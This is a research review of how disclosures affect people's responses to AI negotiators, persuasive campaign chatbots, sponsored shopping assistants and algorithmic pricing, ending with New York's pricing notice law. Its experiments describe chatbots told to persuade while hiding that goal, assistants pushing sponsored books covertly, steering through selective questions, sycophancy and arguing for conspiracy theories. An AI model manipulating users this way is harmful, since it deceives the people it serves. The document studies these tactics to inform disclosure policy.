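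People seem inclined to avoid AI counterparties when they can. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei and colleagues, 2022) used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Responders could choose whom to deal with, and most picked a human over an AI acting for a human, many of them even when it cost them money. A warning could therefore also drive people away from a machine that would have given them a better deal.

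A company's interest in describing its AI as strong depends on whether it benefits when the people facing the AI walk away. A car dealer wants buyers to stay, but a firm bidding against human rivals for a contract would like them to drop out, and it could use a disclosure duty to deter them.

### Stated ability in other experiments

Few experiments have varied what people read about an AI opponent's ability. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026), a review of studies comparing human and computer opponents, found only one that isolated how sophisticated the computer's strategy was.

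*Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest parallel to the auction. Participants played the ultimatum game against humans or algorithms, and the algorithm mimicked human behaviour, optimised its gains or came without an explanation. People generally treated all of these opponents alike. One possible reason is that a responder can already see the offer and need not guess how good the other side is, whereas a bidder has to guess how long her opponent will hold out. The car buyer is more like the bidder, because she does not know how low the dealer will go.

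When nobody describes an AI's ability, people supply their own estimate. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a game in which three players each pick a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. The more reasoning a player expects from the others, the lower she should pick, and if everyone reasons fully, they all pick zero. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and those who chose zero often cited the models' reasoning ability. Both models, 2023 versions that are now obsolete, picked 50. The students' mistake was harmless because any number below 50 would have beaten the models, but crediting the other side with skill it lacks could hurt a negotiator.

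*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reviews earlier work by Shen and Jin on consumer negotiation scenarios. People adjusted their counteroffers less when the other side was an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was larger among people from poorer backgrounds. A dealer who negotiated through an algorithm would benefit from this belief whether or not it was true.

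In their own experiment, with 78 participants in Osaka, Fu and colleagues tested whether it matters whom an AI acts for. Participants divided 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4, which the instructions named. They offered the AI 38.2 points on average and other people 41.7. When the AI offered them less than half, 86% accepted, about the same as with a human. But in a version where the AI's earnings could end up as another participant's payment, 97.6% accepted. Ozkes and colleagues also found people more willing to give up money when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings. These results suggest a drawback to the European Commission's advice that an agent should disclose on whose behalf it acts. The buyer needs to know that the system works for the dealer, but she may bargain less hard once she thinks of the dealer as a person. The effect might well be smaller for a car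 dealer, who is a less sympathetic beneficiary than a fellow student.

### When the label lowers the labelled player's share

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (November 2026), Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri studied how a label affects the party who carries it, whereas all these disclosures concern the person who reads them. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a binding deal and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value by the second. The screen marked each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 participants were human, and they did not know how they appeared to the others.

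In groups with both labels, players marked as AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players marked as human. Players marked as AI were included in slightly fewer final deals (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. The gap began with the first offer, when players marked as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". It remained in deals that all three players accepted.

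The label did not mention skill. Some participants read that the AI players were agents trained on human gameplay, and others that a person might have delegated the decisions to such an agent. The gap was £0.160 per round in the first case and £0.148 in the second, so the possible involvement of a human made little difference. This seems to conflict with the results from Osaka, though here nobody's payment visibly depended on the AI's earnings. If the finding holds for real agents, a car buyer who sends an AI to negotiate for her could get a worse opening offer once it identifies itself as an AI, however well it bargains.

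The deception makes this hard to compare with the auction. It made the test by Godazgar and colleagues cleaner in one respect, because they could put either label on the same kind of player and vary the labels within a session. But their "AI" players were humans and behaved like humans. In the auction, the machines' actual play moved prices about as much as the strongest description did, so a real agent that bargained harder or more generously than a person might soon have changed how the others treated it. At the end, 9.2% of participants also said they had doubted that the AI players were AI, and others may have had doubts they did not admit. The auction's descriptions were true but were not believed more often, since most people who read that they faced a human ended up guessing otherwise.

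## A campaign chatbot that disclosed its instructions

The bidders in the auction read at most a few words about what the designers had trained the AI to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed people an AI's actual instructions, with their opinions at stake rather than 20 pence. In the last week of July 2026, just before the AI Act's notice duty took effect, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

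Each participant rated one policy, drawn at random from a list of 60, on three scales from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated the policy again. The chatbot's instructions came from an earlier British study, where they were the most persuasive of those tested. The instructions were to lead with facts, research findings and expert opinions, and not to reveal that the chatbot's goal was to persuade.

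The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice differed. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. A third group saw the same card with a purpose disclosure added. The disclosure stated the position the chatbot would argue for, said that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion and not to reveal this, described its method, and quoted its instructions word for word. Participants could not skip a card for the first ten seconds, and a banner repeated its main point throughout the chat. The chatbot's server received no information about who had seen which notice, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

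### What the notices changed

People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and people who saw the AI label moved 13.1 points. People who also saw the purpose disclosure moved 6.3 points, so the disclosure roughly halved the effect.

The label had no detectable effect, but a study can miss a real effect if it is too small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They set the limit in advance at 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within the limits, so the label may have changed persuasion by a point or two but is unlikely to have changed it by four.

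Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but they learned little from it. Between 98 and 99% of every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the people who saw no notice mistakenly remembered seeing an AI label.

The purpose disclosure probably worked through what researchers call persuasion knowledge. According to this theory, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994 to explain how consumers respond to advertising, people who recognise the tactic behind a message read it differently and may resist it when they would otherwise have accepted it. The answers people gave after the chat fit the theory. On seven-point scales, those who saw the disclosure scored 0.71 higher than the label group on awareness that someone was trying to persuade them, 0.62 higher on feeling manipulated, and 0.49 higher on counterarguing, which means looking for flaws and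 arguing back in one's head. About 15% of them also argued back in writing, using a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7% in each of the other groups.

Anger hardly changed and stayed below 2 out of 7 in every group. This suggests that people thought harder about the arguments rather than just taking offence at them, as one would want from a disclosure. However, they answered these questions after giving their final opinion of the policy, so some may have reported counterarguing because they had noticed that their opinion hadn't changed. People who saw no notice also averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on the persuasion-knowledge scale, so the disclosure seems to have confirmed what many readers already suspected.

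Part of the drop may be in what people reported rather than what they thought. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion may be reluctant to admit, a few minutes later, that it did. A second survey some weeks later would help settle this.

### AI labels in other experiments

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the label may have failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI, but this can't be the whole explanation. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes, and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, and it was news to most of them, since only 31% of those who saw no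 label thought an AI was the author. Yet the arguments moved people by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). Calling the model an expert may have offset some distrust, but probably not all of it.

A better explanation may be that the force of an argument doesn't depend much on who wrote it. A statistic about drug prices is just as relevant if a machine typed it. But a photograph is good evidence only if somebody took it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered people's belief in what the posts implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

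Results from live conversations conflict. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other ill-founded beliefs they held. The chatbot reduced these beliefs about equally whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an expert. But an expert need not be human, and only 45% of the people in the expert group later wrote something that showed they had thought they were talking to a human.

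Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, went further and told some people that they were debating a person, such as a journalist. Confidence in Covid conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by nearly twice as much when they thought it was a human, whom they considered more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, which weakens the comparison. If the result holds, a chatbot is more persuasive when it passes for a person, at least on health. A presence disclosure removes that advantage, but it has no such effect if everybody already recognises the chatbot as one.

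### Which part of the disclosure worked

The purpose disclosure combined the chatbot's goal, its method and the instruction to hide the goal, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say how much each part contributed. That instruction may have mattered a lot, because it gives people a reason to distrust the campaign beyond its wish to persuade them.

People may need to know much less than a chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which a chatbot tried to change the political views of a total of 3,208 Americans. Some first read a general warning that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change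 in opinion by 48%, a similar reduction to that from the British disclosure. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and was also told which position the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5.

Disclosing the specific aim may still be useful. Each of those two estimates could be off by more than 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. But the result shows that a few sentences about what chatbots in general can do may help a lot.

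That would be useful because a browser or a regulator could show a general warning before any conversation, without relying on the deployer's honesty. But a warning that never changes is especially prone to notice fatigue, and neither study can show how quickly fatigue would set in, because each participant had only one conversation.

The British result also depends on the choice of topics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked their 60 policies from a pool of 688, mostly because people had previously been easy to persuade on them. A chatbot on an average topic would probably move people by less than 12.6 points. The effect of the disclosure seems to depend less on the topic, since it lowered the shift by 6.2 points for the less persuadable half of the policies and by 7.6 for the other half.

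The finding may not extend to sales. Persuasion knowledge should make little difference where the motive is already obvious, as it is with a car dealer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), more than half of the shoppers who knew in advance that a chatbot would promote certain products still chose one of those products.

### Honest campaigns and careful ones

A purpose disclosure also has to be true, and deployers have good reason to distort it. People who saw the British disclosure rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than the label group did. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against organisations that use them. An honest campaign would therefore lose goodwill and half of its persuasive effect, while one that described its chatbot as a friendly source of information would lose neither. Rauchfleisch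 and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

An audit would catch a campaign that lied about its chatbot's instructions, but not one that reworded them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories its users believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot was told to persuade, and by 11.6 points when it was told to inform people and not persuade them, while still giving relevant facts and counterarguments. A campaign that had to publish its instructions could therefore replace "persuade" with "inform" and quite possibly be just as persuasive. The published instructions would be accurate, but they would give readers no reason to be careful.

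One way to avoid this is to make the disclosure independent of the deployer. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that marks manipulative passages in an AI's replies, names the tactic (such as flattery or false scarcity), and explains which hidden incentive it may serve. They had 488 people ask for advice from an AI secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Those who saw the disclosures moved 78% less towards that goal than those who did not. They also had a lower opinion of the AI's ethics and intentions.

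The reduction is larger than the British one, but the two are hard to compare because this AI was designed to manipulate and the interface commented on its replies as they arrived. In an early trial with a cruder version of the AI, people recognised the manipulation on their own and the disclosures added little. A similar tool on a real company's chatbot would have to infer the hidden incentive from the conversation, and a false accusation could put people off good advice.

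### When the message is true

The British chatbot's factual claims were mostly accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had AI models extract 12,681 of them from its messages and check them against the web, and the models rated 95.7% accurate. The disclosure therefore halved the effect of mostly correct information, which makes it harder to treat less persuasion as protection, as the discussion has so far.

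One answer is that this is a real loss. If a public health agency's chatbot explains vaccines accurately, and people discount its explanations because a card has put them on guard, some of them will end up worse informed and possibly ill. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, measured a loss of this kind. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to correct the belief.

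Some participants first read a warning that the model might be biased against their own party, with details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The correction was 28% weaker for them than for people who read no warning, and 23% weaker than for people who read a milder warning without the details about Altman. Of the people who had held the belief strongly, 34% gave it up completely with no warning, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. As in Britain, people who had read the stronger warning argued back more. The warnings contained only true information about Altman, so true information about a source can leave people with less accurate beliefs about the subject. However, the warnings were about the source's politics rather than its purpose, and partisan loyalty may explain much of the effect.

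The other answer is that people ought to discount what an advocate tells them, even if every sentence is true. The British chatbot was instructed to argue for one side, and someone who knows she has heard only half the evidence should change her mind less than someone who believes she has heard a fair summary. Each person was randomly assigned one of 60 policies, including 27 that leaned Conservative and 23 that leaned Labour. The chatbot moved people towards whichever policy they were assigned, so it is very unlikely that all those shifts were improvements.

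An AI can also argue for things that are false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The AI could persuade people to believe the theory as well as to doubt it. People who can't tell which kind of AI they are dealing with are right to be wary of both.

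Ideally, a disclosure would make people resist one-sided messages but still accept sound corrections, and some evidence suggests this can happen. In one version of an experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their conspiracy theory was untrue. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 when the instructions didn't mention persuasion. That difference could be due to chance. The data make a loss of half the effect unlikely, but only 132 people got this warning, so a loss of a third would have been easy to miss. Perhaps evidence against a factual error holds up better under scrutiny than a case for a contested policy does. But the same instructions also assured participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", which must have softened the warning.

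Training people to spot manipulation has had similarly mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 33 experiments in which such training helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got better at judging what was true only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an exercise that taught people how developers train language models lowered their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI by 42%. Those who still gave to charity at the AI's request gave more than untrained donors did, which suggests that the training had not made them suspicious of every request.

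For a campaign on a contested policy, it seems acceptable for disclosure to halve the chatbot's effect, since there is no correct amount of persuasion to preserve. The same loss would not be acceptable for a chatbot that corrects plain errors, so a rule that covers both would need to keep the loss small for the second kind. None of these experiments on disclosing a chatbot's purpose shows whether people who read a disclosure ended up with better opinions. An experiment could test this by giving a comparison group the best case for each side and checking whether the disclosure brought people's opinions closer to that group's.

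### A disclosure with a number in it

The British disclosure covered the chatbot's goal and method but not how persuasive it was. It could have added a performance disclosure such as "People who talk to this chatbot move 12.6 points out of 100 towards its position, on average." A search found no experiments that gave people such a figure. The closest is Orchinik and Rand's warning, which mentions that language models "can sound confident and persuasive" but includes no figure.

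Disclosure of the chatbot's measured effect on opinions would be harder to evade than disclosure of its instructions. A campaign could replace "persuade" with "inform" in the instructions, but it would still have to report about the same average shift if the chatbot remained as persuasive. It is unknown how readers would respond. Some would be more careful, others might take a large shift as a sign that the arguments are good, and many would presumably assume that the average doesn't apply to them.

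The figure "12.6 points" would also be wrong for the people who read it on the card. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points when they had seen no notice but 6.3 when they had read the purpose disclosure, and printing a figure on the same card might lower that again. A regulator would have to choose between printing the effect on people who have had no warning, which is a better guide to the chatbot's strength, and the effect on people who have read the card, which is closer to what the reader wants to know.

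## A shopping assistant with sponsored labels

The campaign chatbot lost about half its effect once people had read what it was for. A warning and labels reduced the effect of a shopping assistant that promoted certain books by much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book, to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore, on average, as good a match as the others, and someone choosing at random would have taken one 20% of the time.

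### Five versions of the shop

Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of the results. Everyone else talked to an AI assistant that suggested five books at a time. The assistant ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the placement version, the assistant put the sponsored book first and the shop showed the catalogue's descriptions. In the persuasion version, the assistant wrote the descriptions and was told to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention sponsorship.

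In the labelled version, the assistant pushed just as hard, but shoppers read a warning that it would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. In the hidden version, the assistant had to promote the sponsored book without anyone noticing, for instance by writing descriptions of similar length for all five books.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detected the promotion | Preferred the book to $1, before and after learning the truth |
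|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference, and the gap of 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. The assistant's wording mattered far more, adding 34.4 points to the result from placement alone. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, and often tied the book to the reader's tastes. The other books got caveats, or a flat line that could have been a genre label. People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the assistant had described the other books this way. However, the assistants adapted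 their tactics to each conversation, so the tactics may not have caused the choices.

The seller lost about 20 points when the assistant hid the promotion, mostly because the assistant had to tone these tactics down. Labelled persuasion beat hidden persuasion by 14.8 points. A seller who wants to avoid complaints about secret advertising would therefore do better to label the promotion and push hard than to hide the promotion, and a labelling rule gives the seller no reason to push less.

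### What a fall of 5.7 points means

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the warning and labels would make people less likely to choose a sponsored book. The share choosing one fell by 5.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. If the labels did nothing, a difference this large would still come up about one time in ten. The researchers compared each version of the shop with every other, and making ten comparisons raises the risk that one looks impressive by luck. Correcting for this widens the interval, which then runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8.

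Labels may still have an effect that this study was too small to detect reliably. The researchers chose a sample of about 400 people per version to detect differences of around 10 points. They would have needed about 1,200 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 5.7 points.

Another weakness of the comparison is that persuasion without labels was tested in January 2026 and persuasion with labels in February, in a separate experiment. If the February participants were easier to persuade, the comparison understates how well the labels worked, and if they were harder to persuade, it overstates it. The results also vary a lot between models. With GPT-5.2, the share of people choosing a sponsored book rose from 47.6% without labels to 60.0% with them, while with the other four models it fell by between 3 and 14 points. Each figure comes from only about 80 people, so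 the differences between models may be noise.

The data are strong evidence that the labels did not halve the effect. Without labels, persuasion added 34.4 points to what placement achieved, and with labels it added 28.7, about a sixth less. Halving the effect would have required a drop of 17 points, which is outside even the wider interval.

### What shoppers noticed and what they kept

After choosing a book, people said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. The detection figures in the table are the average share of each person's named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most people who failed to detect the sponsored books had noticed no bias at all. With unlabelled persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did usually named sponsored books.

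With the warning and labels, 39.9% reported bias. The other 60% may still have understood the disclosure, because a shopper can know that a book is sponsored and see no bias in an assistant that was open about it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to what the assistant was telling them. That may be right, but the survey could not test it because it had no questions about whether people had seen the labels or what they thought the labels meant.

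People then chose between keeping the book and taking $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each version, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers infer that the assistants had really convinced people, since those who had been talked into a book were as willing to keep it as anyone else. But the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others, which would also produce this result. Real sponsors may sell worse or more expensive products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites tests by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a soft nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

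Finally, the researchers told everyone about the promotion, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, including the labelled one, where 23 people switched from the book to the dollar and 3 switched the other way. These people had already read that the chatbot would promote products, so they apparently learned something from the fuller explanation that they had not learned from the labels. The researchers also described the study as one about manipulation by AI, which is more alarming than "Sponsored".

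### Why the campaign lost more than the shop

The British disclosure reduced the campaign chatbot's effect by about half, while the labels reduced the shopping assistant's effect by about a sixth. The true gap may be smaller, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's interval for the disclosure includes a reduction of only a third, and the uncorrected interval for the labels includes a reduction of slightly more than a third. Still, the results probably do differ, for several possible reasons that no one has tested directly.

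One possible explanation is the wording. The British card described the chatbot's instruction to change people's opinions, whereas "Sponsored" describes a book. Salvi and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and it fits the assistant's tactics, since much of the persuasion seems to have come from dull descriptions of the four unlabelled books. But the shoppers had also read a warning about the chatbot itself.

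Another experiment suggests that describing an AI's behaviour is not always enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw a banner that also stated the harm this can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. This result makes the wording explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out, because a banner is easier to ignore than a card that stays on the screen for ten seconds.

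The quoted instructions may instead explain the difference. They exposed a deception, because they told the chatbot to hide its goal, whereas the label disclosed an ordinary commercial practice. Quoting the labelled assistant's instructions would have been less damaging, since they told it to disclose sponsorship whenever it mentioned a sponsored book.

Low stakes could also explain why shoppers didn't resist. The book was free, and most people preferred a dollar to it. If all five books look fine, taking the one the assistant recommends saves effort and has no downside. But low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the British participants had nothing at stake either.

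Persuasion may work differently for opinions than for purchases. Many people already have a view on a tax or a housing policy that they can defend, but a shopper looking at five unfamiliar novels has none. The experiments also measured persuasion by which book shoppers chose, which can hide a change in how much they liked it. If the labels halved a shopper's enthusiasm for the sponsored book but she still liked it slightly more than the other four, she would choose it anyway, and the researchers would record no effect. A scale from 0 to 100, like the one in the British study, would have shown the change.

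Shoppers may also have trusted the assistant as an adviser on their side, as people often do with human advisers who have conflicts of interest. The British chatbot openly came from a campaign, so people trusted it less to begin with.

To separate these explanations, researchers could test the British card in the bookshop. Everyone would use the same persuasive assistant in the same week. Researchers would randomly assign each shopper to see no notice, the "Sponsored" labels, a sentence saying that the assistant had instructions to steer them towards sponsored books, or that sentence with the instructions quoted. Half of the shoppers would pay with their own money. Separately, half would read that the assistant worked for the shop, and the rest that it was there to help them. Everyone would choose a book and rate the books from 0 to 100. If the plain sentence worked and the labels didn't,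 the wording would probably be the reason. If only the quoted version worked, the reason would probably be the quoted instructions. If a notice lowered the ratings but didn't change the choices, the two studies would differ mostly because of how they measured persuasion. About 130 people per notice would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 17 points, which is as large as the British effect. Testing whether money or trust changes the effect would take many more people.

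### Keeping the sponsor out of the answer

Ads in ChatGPT work differently from the persuasive bookshop. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), they are labelled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. The label originally read "Sponsored", but MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had changed it to "Ad". The closest equivalent in the book experiments is the placement version, where the assistant did not argue for anything. Removing the persuasion would have cut the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 26.8%, while adding labels cut it only to 55.5%. If the same holds for ChatGPT, separating ads from answers protects users much more than labelling them does.

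The statement that advertisements do not influence answers is a purpose disclosure, and users must take it on trust. Most shoppers in the experiments did not notice when an assistant was trying hard to sell them something, so they would be unlikely to notice if this promise were broken. A lot of money depends on the promise, since OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised revenue from these advertisements at $1 billion by the end of August.

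In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. A business sponsors the agent, so any persuasion would again be part of the conversation. Someone who has clicked on an advertisement presumably knows that the agent works for a business, but not how hard it has been told to sell.

Users can counter slanted descriptions themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This may work because a table has the same columns for every product, which makes it harder to describe one at length and dismiss the rest in a line.

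### Steering through questions

An assistant can also favour a sponsor without slanting any description. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated an assistant that steers shoppers only through the questions it asks.

One example compares two pairs of headphones, A at $103 and B at $114. B scores 10 out of 10 for comfort and A scores 4, while both score 6 for battery life. On a third feature, which could be sound quality, A scores 9 and B scores 4. Suppose the maker of B is the sponsor, and the assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares mostly about sound, somewhat about comfort and least about battery life truthfully answers "comfort". Given only this answer, a recommender chooses B, which is worth 0.53 to her on Li's scale, although A would have been worth 0.76. Another shopper, who cares most about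 comfort, gives the same answer. He also gets B, which is the right pair for him, and nobody could tell from the two conversations which shopper had lost out.

Li ran 40 cases of this kind. One AI model asked a question, a simulated shopper answered honestly, and a model that did not know who the sponsor was recommended a product. After neutral questions, it recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's, the figure was 70%, and the shopper was worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none. When the questioner knew only that the platform would benefit from one product, and was told to remain helpful, the figure stayed at 40%. In this simulation, a mild incentive was not enough to cause steering without an explicit instruction.

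A "Sponsored" label on pair B would be accurate but would not help the shopper who cares about sound. She would see a sponsored product that fits what she just said she wants, and could reasonably conclude that the sponsorship had not harmed her. The platform might even argue that B needs no label, because nobody paid to change the ranking. A useful purpose disclosure would also have to cover the assistant's questions, such as "Sellers pay us, and this affects what we ask you."

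Checking only whether the recommendation fits the shopper's answer would not catch the steering either. An AI judge examined 20 of the steered cases and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five left the shopper clearly worse off. But the judge also found that in all 20 cases the question had failed to cover the real trade-off between the products. An auditor would therefore need to examine the questions alongside the products' features.

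The simulation had no human shoppers, and a real shopper might mention sound quality without being asked. In Li's cases, a neutral follow-up question removed almost all of the loss. A shopper who knew about this kind of steering could get much the same protection by saying what she cares about before the assistant asks.

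## New York's notice on personalised prices

A shop that learns what a customer cares about can also use that knowledge to estimate how much she will pay. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, enacted in May 2025 as part of the state budget, requires sellers whose algorithms set a customer's price from her personal data to display this sentence beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". This is a very limited profile disclosure, but ordinary retailers have to make it.

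The Act is section 349-a of the state's General Business Law, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* gives its text. Sellers must give notice when they show a consumer in New York a price for a specific good or service that an algorithm set using personal data. Personal data means anything that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a specific consumer or device", which covers a purchase history and presumably a phone's battery level. A price that changes only with demand or stock needs no notice. The seller must show the notice at the same time as the price, near it and in the same medium, in wording that the average consumer can easily see and understand.

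Insurers and many financial institutions are exempt from the notice requirement, as are prices offered to existing subscribers that are lower than the price in their contract. Taxi and ride-hailing companies may use a passenger's location without a notice, but only to calculate the fare from the distance and duration of the trip.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and she must first send the seller a letter with a deadline for correcting the violation. If the seller carries on, a court can order it to stop and impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The law firm Proskauer points out that the Act does not define what counts as one violation, which could be one customer, one sale, one display or one day. The maximum penalty for leaving the notice off a page that 100,000 people viewed in a day could therefore be $1,000 or $100 million.

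If the car buyer lived in New York, she would probably see the notice with each of the dealer's offers, since the system used her data to decide how far to lower the price. Unlike the EU's duty, the Act also covers a price that an AI works out and a human salesman offers, because an algorithm has still set it. It is less clear how the salesman should give the notice if he says the price aloud, because the Act seems to be designed for written prices.

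### A discount and a surcharge with the same notice

The notice tells a buyer that the seller set the price using an algorithm and her personal data, but not which data it used, what it inferred from them, or whether she is paying more or less than other people.

If Ana has not opened a ride-hailing app for a month, its algorithm might offer her a ride for $17 instead of the usual $20 to win her back. If Ben's phone battery is at 4%, the algorithm might infer that he has no time to shop around and charge him $24 for the same ride. Ben's case is plausible, since Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that New York's city council has cited a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged people with low batteries more.

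Ana and Ben see the same sentence, and it is true for both. If Ana takes it as a warning and finds a taxi for $20, she loses $3. If Ben takes it to mean he is getting a loyalty discount, he pays $4 too much. The best response for both is to check another app, so the notice may still be useful as a reminder to compare prices, but Ben is paying more because he can't easily do that.

Making the company add the word "discount" or "surcharge" would not help much, because it could declare $24 the standard fare, give most riders $4 off and give Ben nothing. Everyone would pay the same as before, with no surcharge to declare. A comparison with other customers would be harder to evade. If they saw "Riders paid $20 on average for this trip today", Ana would know to accept and Ben would know to look elsewhere. In *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law*, Nguyen (2025), a former chief technologist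 of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), suggests something similar. Companies would have to disclose which data they use and the range and average of their prices over the past six months. This would work well for groceries but less well for used cars, because no two are quite the same.

### Why the sentence survived in court

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, six days before the Act was due to take effect. It argued that the notice violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech and also limits the government's power to make people say things. The state agreed not to enforce the Act while the case was pending. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October, and the Act took effect on 10 November. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025)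 excerpts his opinion at length.

A law that restricts commercial speech must directly advance a substantial public interest without restricting too much. Courts are more lenient when a law only requires a seller to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its goods or services. Such a law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as informing consumers, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. This is called the Zauderer test, after a 1985 Supreme Court case. The state does not need empirical evidence to meet the test, so much of the case depended on whether the sentence New York required counted as factual.

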